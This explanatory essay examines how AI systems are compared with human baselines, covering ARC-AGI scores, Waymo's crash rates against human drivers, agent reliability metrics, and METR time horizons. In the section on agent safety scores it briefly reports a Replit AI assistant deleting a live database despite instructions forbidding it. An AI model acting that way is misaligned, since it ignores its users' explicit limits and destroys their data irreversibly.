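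*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin 2010), a reply to Cheng, uses an example AI researchers call the Nixon Diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Feature selection means finding out which properties make a difference to the outcome. It rules out irrelevant classes, such as people with Nixon's shoe size, but religion and party are both relevant to pacifism. To settle from frequencies whether Nixon was probably a pacifist, one would need data on Quaker Republicans.

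Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. They imagine a hospital with two statistical models, each of which gives every patient a probability of readmission. Both models match the real frequencies in every class that anyone has checked, yet they disagree about many individual patients. The hospital can reconcile them like this:

1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than, say, 5 percentage points.
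2. Separate those for whom model A predicts the higher risk from those for whom model B does, and take the larger group.
3. Check how many people in that group were readmitted. The two average predictions differ by more than 5 points, so at least one is wrong by more than 2.5.
4. Correct that model for the group, and start again.

If model A predicts 10% on average for 1,000 such patients and model B predicts 30%, and 250 of them come back, then A was too low by 15 points and B was too high by 5. Every correction reduces a model's squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end. For models that are already fairly good, Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes on the order of 800 rounds and at most about 34,000 records to make the predictions agree within 5 points for 95% of patients.

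They do not claim that this solves the problem for a single case, because the next patient may be among the 5% for whom the models still disagree. The method also needs thousands of recorded outcomes from the same population as the new cases. A developer who replaces an AI model every few months may never collect that many for one version, and people who estimate the risk of extinction have no such records.

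These remedies are all meant to improve predictions. Even a hospital that knew every surgeon's exact risk for every patient would still have to decide whether the robot should match the average surgeon, the best one or whoever is on duty. Self-driving cars raise the same question, because a car can be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a careful one. The right comparison group depends on what the comparison is for. If the robot would replace the surgeon on duty, the comparison with her matters most to the patient, while a claim that robots have overtaken the surgical profession would need a comparison with the best surgeons.

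### What "human level" means on a benchmark

The same choice affects claims that an AI system has reached human level. ARC-AGI-2 is a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, made up of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid changing according to an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, the foundation that runs it, ARC Prize (2025), listed two human scores. Members of its human panel averaged 60%, but the panel as a whole scored 100% because each task was solved by at least two people.

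At the time, the best AI systems scored only a few percent. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since reached about 85%, and newer systems may have gone higher. That score is well above the human average but below the panel's 100%, so whether it exceeds human level depends on the comparison group.

No individual in the study is known to have scored 100%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that they tested 407 people and kept a task only if at least two of them had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The 100% figure largely results from this filter. The average also depends on how the results are counted. People succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts, including attempts at tasks the researchers later dropped, and the paper gives averages of 66% and 75% using other methods.

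A group can score close to 100% even if none of its members does very well. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving every puzzle, and their successes are independent, at least two of them will solve a given puzzle 99.6% of the time. The filter also lets some very hard puzzles through by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is about a 26% chance that two or more succeed.

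People could pool AI systems in the same way. The best entry in the 2020 competition on the earlier version, ARC-AGI-1, solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues note that 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team. Comparing one system with one person, or a group of systems with a group of people, would be fairer than comparing one system with a panel of people.

The two baselines had already caused confusion on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports scores of 64.2% for the average person and 98% for the panel. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power, which Chollet and colleagues describe as "surpassing the nominal human baseline". Both scores are above the average person's but below the panel's. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from public puzzles and the model's from a partly hidden set.

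*H-ARC* (2024), a study of people recruited online, found that for 98.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the task solved it. It adds that the share would probably rise if 1,000 people tried each task. This is good evidence that people can in principle solve the tasks, which was the study's aim. It is much weaker evidence of how well any one person would do, and a baseline that rises with the number of people tested is a strange target for a single system.

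The gap between the average and the panel can also reflect what people happen to know. *ARCANA* (2026) reports that people averaged 69% on its benchmark of reasoning by analogy, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of the remaining tasks relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of the six participants who tried it knew the law, and that person solved it. The other five count as failures of reasoning in the average, although they may have failed only because they didn't know the law.

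ARC Prize has since changed which humans it compares AI against. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules of small game-like environments without instructions, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level was originally the second-best human player. ARC Prize found that this gave luck too much influence and switched to the median player. Together with another change to the scoring, this raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the choice of comparison group does not always matter much.

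The foundation also says humans can solve 100% of these environments, since at least two people beat each one. In its table of the 25 public environments, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### Who the test-takers were

A human baseline also depends on how many people took the test and how hard they tried. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), only two people had tested the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, participants got $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. To earn the most, a participant would skip the hard puzzles, and the median time on a puzzle was only 2.3 minutes. Their 60% score may therefore be lower than what the same people would have scored with a day. By contrast, the o3 preview used an estimated $20,000 of computing per task for its best ARC-AGI-1 score.

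Chollet and colleagues found large differences between individual participants, but no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill or experience with mathematics. Professional background would almost certainly matter more on a test of surgery or law.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes, as a general standard, comparing an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks under the same conditions. It includes the education requirement because real-world work needs knowledge and abilities that people usually develop through schooling. This sample is a sensible choice for measuring general ability, but it would be a poor one for judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, where the relevant comparison may be with trained biologists.

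For tests of chemical and biological risk, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommends that developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and anything about the recruitment that probably biased the sample. They should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, including the parts that don't concern human baselines. It found noticeable differences between the standard and the reports, and suggested that the developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other's best practices.

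## Self-driving cars compared with human drivers

People have compared AI with humans more thoroughly at driving than at any other job. Self-driving cars and human drivers use the same streets, and exposure is measured in recorded miles, whereas Vance's estimate relies on a guess at the number of decisions. The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest record. Its June 2026 report covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. A later Waymo release, which covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June, gives reductions of 95% and 82%.

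The 95% figure is based on only 3 serious crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 expected over that distance at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The 82% figure is much more certain because it is based on about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected at the human rate.

Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The June 2026 figures show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries,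 compared with an expected 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

A crash rate depends first on what counts as a crash. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* lists 20 times something touched one of its cars, including once when the wind blew a plastic sign stand into the car. Only 2 of the 20 were serious enough for a federal database of crashes that were reported to the police and left a vehicle needing a tow. The failure rate per million miles was therefore 20 if every contact counts, or 2 if only the crashes that qualify for the database count. Human drivers don't report contacts as minor as the one with the sign stand, so crash counts based on their reports leave these out.

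Waymo now concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to miss. It works out the human baseline, which it calls a benchmark, as follows:

1. Take police records of crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes, rather than the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A collision usually involves only one Waymo, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison.
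3. Include every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.
4. Raise the number of human injury crashes by about 47%, because the US road safety agency estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
5. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crashes are generally more common in dense parts of a city.

Ignoring fault is fair to both sides, because the human figure also includes drivers whom somebody else hit. The correction for unreported crashes is more debatable. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, so a national estimate may not fit any of them exactly. It does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes that deploy airbags, although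 some of those probably go unreported too.

The choice of city matters more than this correction. These are the rates per million miles in the release to June 2026:

| City | Serious-injury crashes, humans | Injury crashes, humans | Injury crashes, Waymo | Waymo's reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.17 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
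| Atlanta | 0.22 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

A hypothetical automated car with 0.20 serious-injury crashes per million miles would be twice as dangerous as human drivers in Phoenix and about half as dangerous as human drivers in San Francisco. Someone could therefore make it look dangerous or safe by choosing which city's drivers to compare it with.

Waymo's injury rates vary much less from city to city than human drivers' rates do, so the reductions in the last column depend largely on the human rates. If human drivers in San Francisco had the same injury crash rate as those in Phoenix, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 66%, with no change in how its cars drive.

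The human figures also change over time. In the edition covering the period to March 2026, Waymo gave human rates of 0.12 serious-injury crashes per million miles for Phoenix and 0.44 for San Francisco. One likely reason for the changes is that the baseline depends on where the taxis drive, so it shifts when they start to serve different districts.

### An independent count

According to Quartz, critics have called for more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies it took part in. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, produced one in July 2026. The preprint relies on Waymo for the mileage, but IIHS counted the crashes itself.

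To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed minor incidents from the companies' reports instead of adjusting the human count. They read descriptions of 736 crashes that involved automated cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no prominent name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

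For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses".

Teoh and colleagues confirm Waymo's main finding, that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but their figures for San Francisco differ widely from Waymo's. They found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. They also put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.28 per million miles, while Waymo currently puts it at 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most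 weight to the districts where its taxis are busiest. Even compared with the lower human rate, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The finding that they injure fewer people is therefore more certain than any particular percentage.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the companies' reports, and found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had marked as not reportable. Counting every crash with police involvement would have given about 180 crashes across all companies instead of 159, a difference that would barely affect the result.

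Another concern is that the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the descriptions from every company that files them and identify which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the companies' framing. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but this is a reason for caution about one of the most favourable findings of Teoh and colleagues, that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. That figure is also based on only two crashes.

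Jang's own analysis uses the recorded points of contact instead of the companies' descriptions of the crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. So automated cars do seem to be the ones that get hit, even without relying on the companies' accounts.

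### Empty cars and missing companies

A human-driven car always carries at least one person who can be hurt, whereas a robotaxi often drives empty between passengers. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Jang compared how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars caused an injury, and found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference.

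Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and that its airbags go off even when its cars are empty. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they do explain part of it. In the IIHS data, 15 of 33 crashes with occupied Waymos involved an injury or a possible injury, against 6 of 31 with empty ones. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had involved injuries at the same rate as those of occupied cars, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%.

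A passenger who wants to know how safe the ride is should correct for robotaxis that drive empty. A city that wants fewer people in hospital doesn't need to, because an empty car puts fewer people at risk. However, Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse this benefit.

The comparison also leaves out much driving. Waymo's figures cover surface streets, and the company says that it has limited freeway mileage and that none of its current cities gets much snow. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% of Waymo's happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. In the dark, the shares were 41% for Waymo and 27% for human drivers. Nobody has published the mileage on each kind of road or at each time of day, so it is hard to say whether these differences favour Waymo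 or the human drivers.

The comparison also needs a reference class for self-driving cars. In practice this is Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise in driverless operation, but without the mileage we can't tell how bad that is. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the available figures probably make self-driving cars as a group look safer than they are.

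In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month and location.

### Which human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, because it wants to measure how its cars affect road safety as it is now. This baseline makes sense for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, provided that the robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers.

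A robotaxi more often replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, who may be more careful than average, or more tired. Waymo says there are no public records of these drivers' crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, made an early attempt at the comparison in San Francisco, using figures for Uber drivers and another set of ride-hailing data that Cruise had reported. They found that automated test cars with a human safety driver on board crashed about as often as the ride-hailing drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles from its pilot service, so the study provides little evidence about its cars today.

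Insurance claims allow a comparison with people in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million driverless miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people in the latest cars. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. The injury figures imply that people in the latest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, but this advantage hardly affects the comparison with Waymo.

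Leaving out drunk and distracted drivers would make a bigger difference, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they cause half of all injury crashes in a tenth of the miles. The remaining drivers would then have 56% of the average crash rate, and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average. To match Waymo's record, a group of drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Some groups may manage that, but being sober seems unlikely to be enough on its own.

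The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures self-driving cars against "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. People judge one another the same way, and don't accept the fact that the average includes drunk drivers as an excuse for bad driving. But this standard is difficult to turn into a crash rate, because the same person may drive attentively in the morning and look at a phone in the evening, and no record separates careful miles from careless ones.

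Engineers simulate a careful driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) surveys such models, including one that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe published in 2021. To count as careful, a simulated driver has to notice a risk in time. The models then use factors such as its reaction time and how hard it can slow down to calculate how it brakes.

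Waymo's version is a simulated driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". When another road user does something dangerous, NIEON responds after a delay based on how people respond when they are watching the road. The delay is shorter when the danger becomes obvious more quickly. NIEON then brakes harder and harder up to a maximum, and it can also swerve. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company uses the model as a pass mark. Waymo puts its own system and NIEON into situations where someone else creates the danger, and compares how often each of them collides and how often the collisions cause injury.

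NIEON is better than any real driver in one respect, because it always has its eyes on the conflict. Waymo decides how good it is in other respects. The company can make the test stricter by shortening NIEON's response time, which is roughly like choosing a driver from a faster percentile of the population. Someone still has to decide how quickly a careful and competent driver responds. The test also covers only responses to other people's mistakes, so a system could pass it and still cause crashes.

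Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars both with how people actually drive and with how well a person could drive. They warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". Waymo agrees that its crash figures do not establish whether a car is safe, and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a car is ready for the road.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

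Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to make a separate claim about deaths. Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can drive many miles without one. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had none about a third of the time.

The Poisson formula, which gives the probability of a number of rare and independent events, shows how far a fleet must drive. If the death rate is *r* per mile and the fleet drives *m* miles, the expected number of deaths is *rm*, and the probability of exactly *k* deaths is:

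P(k) = (rm)^k × e^(−rm) / k!

For no deaths at all, this reduces to e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs a distance so long that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = 3.00 / r

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million.

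Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes killed anyone, its 271 million miles fall just short of that first target for miles without a death. But the target depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, a fleet would need only 214 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven more than that.

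The unit matters even more. The national rate counts deaths per vehicle mile, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once, even though it is a fatal crash for both drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion human miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a claim of parity with human drivers would require 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. Waymo's present mileage could therefore support the claim with one fatal crash, but not quite with two. The comparison is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and covers whole urban areas, and Waymo has since added Atlanta.

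Matching the human death rate would also be a much weaker result than Waymo has shown for injuries. A fleet would have to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate is 80% below the national rate. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, driving the remaining miles would take more than five years.

The formula assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and expanding to new places. The company pools the miles from all its releases, saying that this is normal in vehicle safety research and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. The pooled miles are a reasonable measure of what the fleet has done so far, but they are weaker evidence about next month's software, which could contain a fault that no earlier version had. If the count restarted with each new version, reaching 275 million miles would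 take well over a year at the current pace, and Waymo would probably have replaced that version by then.

Simulation is a quicker way to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many deaths, but the simulations cover only crashes that humans had already had, so they cannot measure how often the cars would cause fatal crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

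## Whether an equal error rate means an equal risk

Waymo counts crashes that cause an injury separately from crashes that cause a serious one, so a reader can see that its cars have fewer of both. Most comparisons of AI with people give only an error rate. To get from there to risk, one also needs to know how many of the errors somebody catches and how much harm the rest do:

expected harm per task = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average harm of an uncaught error

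Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist and an AI system each get 10 prescriptions in 1,000 wrong. The pharmacist's errors tend to look odd, so her colleagues catch 9 of the 10. The AI's errors look plausible, so the same colleagues catch only 5. One of the pharmacist's errors reaches a patient, compared with five of the AI's. If the AI's uncaught errors also do twice as much harm on average, the AI does ten times as much harm as the pharmacist at the same error rate. The AI could also be the safer of the two, if most of its errors were minor ones such as misspelt addresses.

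The formula gives an average, so it also doesn't show whether the errors happen one at a time or all at once. This matters more for AI than for pharmacists, because thousands of copies of one model can run on the same day.

### Four properties that an error rate leaves out

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure aspects of AI agents' performance that success rates don't measure. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or changing a booking. The researchers took four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and divided them into twelve metrics. They call these properties reliability, a broader use of the word than the probability of doing a task without failing.

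| Property | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Tools that fail; data in a different format; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence give warning of a failure? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
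| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it breaks a rule; how severe the violations are |

Two agents can have the same success rate but very different consistency. Suppose one agent always solves 90 out of 100 tasks and never solves the other 10, while another solves each of the 100 tasks nine times out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a single task. Over many runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64.

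A company can find the 10 tasks the consistent agent fails and give them to someone else. It can't do that with the inconsistent agent, but inconsistency can also be useful, because the company can run that agent three times and take the majority result. If the runs are independent, this raises the success rate from 90% to 97.2%, whereas the consistent agent stays at 90% however often it runs.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate after a change by the success rate before it, and capping the result at 1. If an agent handles 80% of requests to "cancel my subscription" but only 60% of requests to "end my plan", its score is 0.75. A test that used only the first wording would give a success rate of 80%, but the rate would be lower in practice because some customers would use the second. A human clerk would hardly notice the difference between the two requests.

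Predictability includes calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. But an agent that claims 90% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, which someone needs to know to decide which results to check. The Brier score combines the two, using the same squared error applied to the forecasts for the surgeon's patients. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents for their confidence after each task. A warning at that point can stop someone from relying on a wrong answer, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

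The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a severe one in 1%. The scale therefore treats the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, which may be adequate for wrong refunds but is much too small a difference for disasters. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall score. In one of the incidents that prompted their study, an AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

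### How much the newer models improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys.

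Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its data, and made its tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose only slightly, although the models became much more accurate. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents usually coped with broken tools, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Outcomes were fairly inconsistent for all the models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, possibly because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it. On GAIA, a new model may therefore give a better estimate of how many of its answers are wrong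 without being better at identifying which ones.

The overall score rose only slightly, but it excludes safety, which improved more. The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Because risk depends so much on severity, the headline finding probably understates the newer models' improvement, at least for this kind of work. However, another language model judged the violations, and 26 airline tasks give few chances to observe a rare, severe failure.

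The study also has no human baseline. It shows that models with similar success rates can fail in quite different ways, but not whether a person with the same success rate would be more consistent or give better warning of failure. People are inconsistent too, but their consistency is hard to measure because someone who gets the same task five times will remember it.

Better accuracy should eventually fix the inconsistency. An agent with a 75% success rate can have a consistency score as low as 0.25, but one with a 99% success rate cannot score below 0.96, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. But better accuracy does not limit how severe the remaining failures are, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time can still cause a disaster whenever it fails.

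### Equal on short tasks, unequal on long ones

An AI system that matches people on one-hour tasks may not match them on day-long tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, and AI agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

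The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the minutes a human would need. This is a constant *hazard rate*, like that of a radioactive atom. If T50 is the 50% time horizon, then:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T50)

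Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord argues that this happens because long tasks have many steps and agents seldom recover from a failed one.

The same formula gives the length of task an agent can do at any other success rate. For 80%:

T80 = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 × T50

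For a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the results are:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

A model that succeeds half the time on two-day office tasks would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

Ord found that people did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% for 6 hours and 6.25% for 12, which doesn't fit its own rule that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.) People still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. One possible reason is that they are better at noticing and correcting a failed step.

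Ord also raises the possibility that the human data combine results from people of different ability. Suppose half of a group have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The group succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, so a constant hazard rate would predict a 7% success rate on 10-hour tasks. The actual rate would be 25%, almost all of it from the more able half, even though nobody in the group becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

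#### Testing the model on newer systems

In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 3 hours and 6 minutes, well short of the 5.2 hours that Ord's formula predicts. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but a longer 50% horizon would only widen the gap. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, had already found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate implies about three times.

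By then Ord had already given up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a new analysis that adds a number k for how the hazard changes:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview lies between the two predictions.

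Suppose a person and an agent with these values both have a 50% time horizon of two hours, so their error rates on two-hour tasks are equal. On 16-hour tasks, the person succeeds 22% of the time and the agent 9%. On 15-minute tasks, the person succeeds 73% of the time and the agent 82%. An employer who tested both only on two-hour tasks would find no difference, and could overrate the agent for a job with longer tasks or underrate it for a job with shorter ones.

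Whether people and AI agents differ in this way is uncertain. Tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for a model, and mixing easy tasks with hard ones has the same effect as mixing able people with less able ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR publishes cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. In repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence that it does, and some evidence against it for five of the leading models in METR's older data. The results on particular models deserve caution because the analysis depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and the paper is a preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The general point about mixtures has long been well established in demography.

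OpenAI's figures for its own research work have the same ambiguity. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. If the hazard were constant and the tasks otherwise alike, doubling the length would have reduced 46% to 21%. The agents did better than that, perhaps because they recover from mistakes or because some of the longer tasks were easy. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

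Dangerous work calls for knowing the length of task an agent can do with at least 99% success, but the data give very little help in estimating it. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that two curves which fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The 14 minutes in the table above falls in that range, so it should not be taken as an estimate for any real model.

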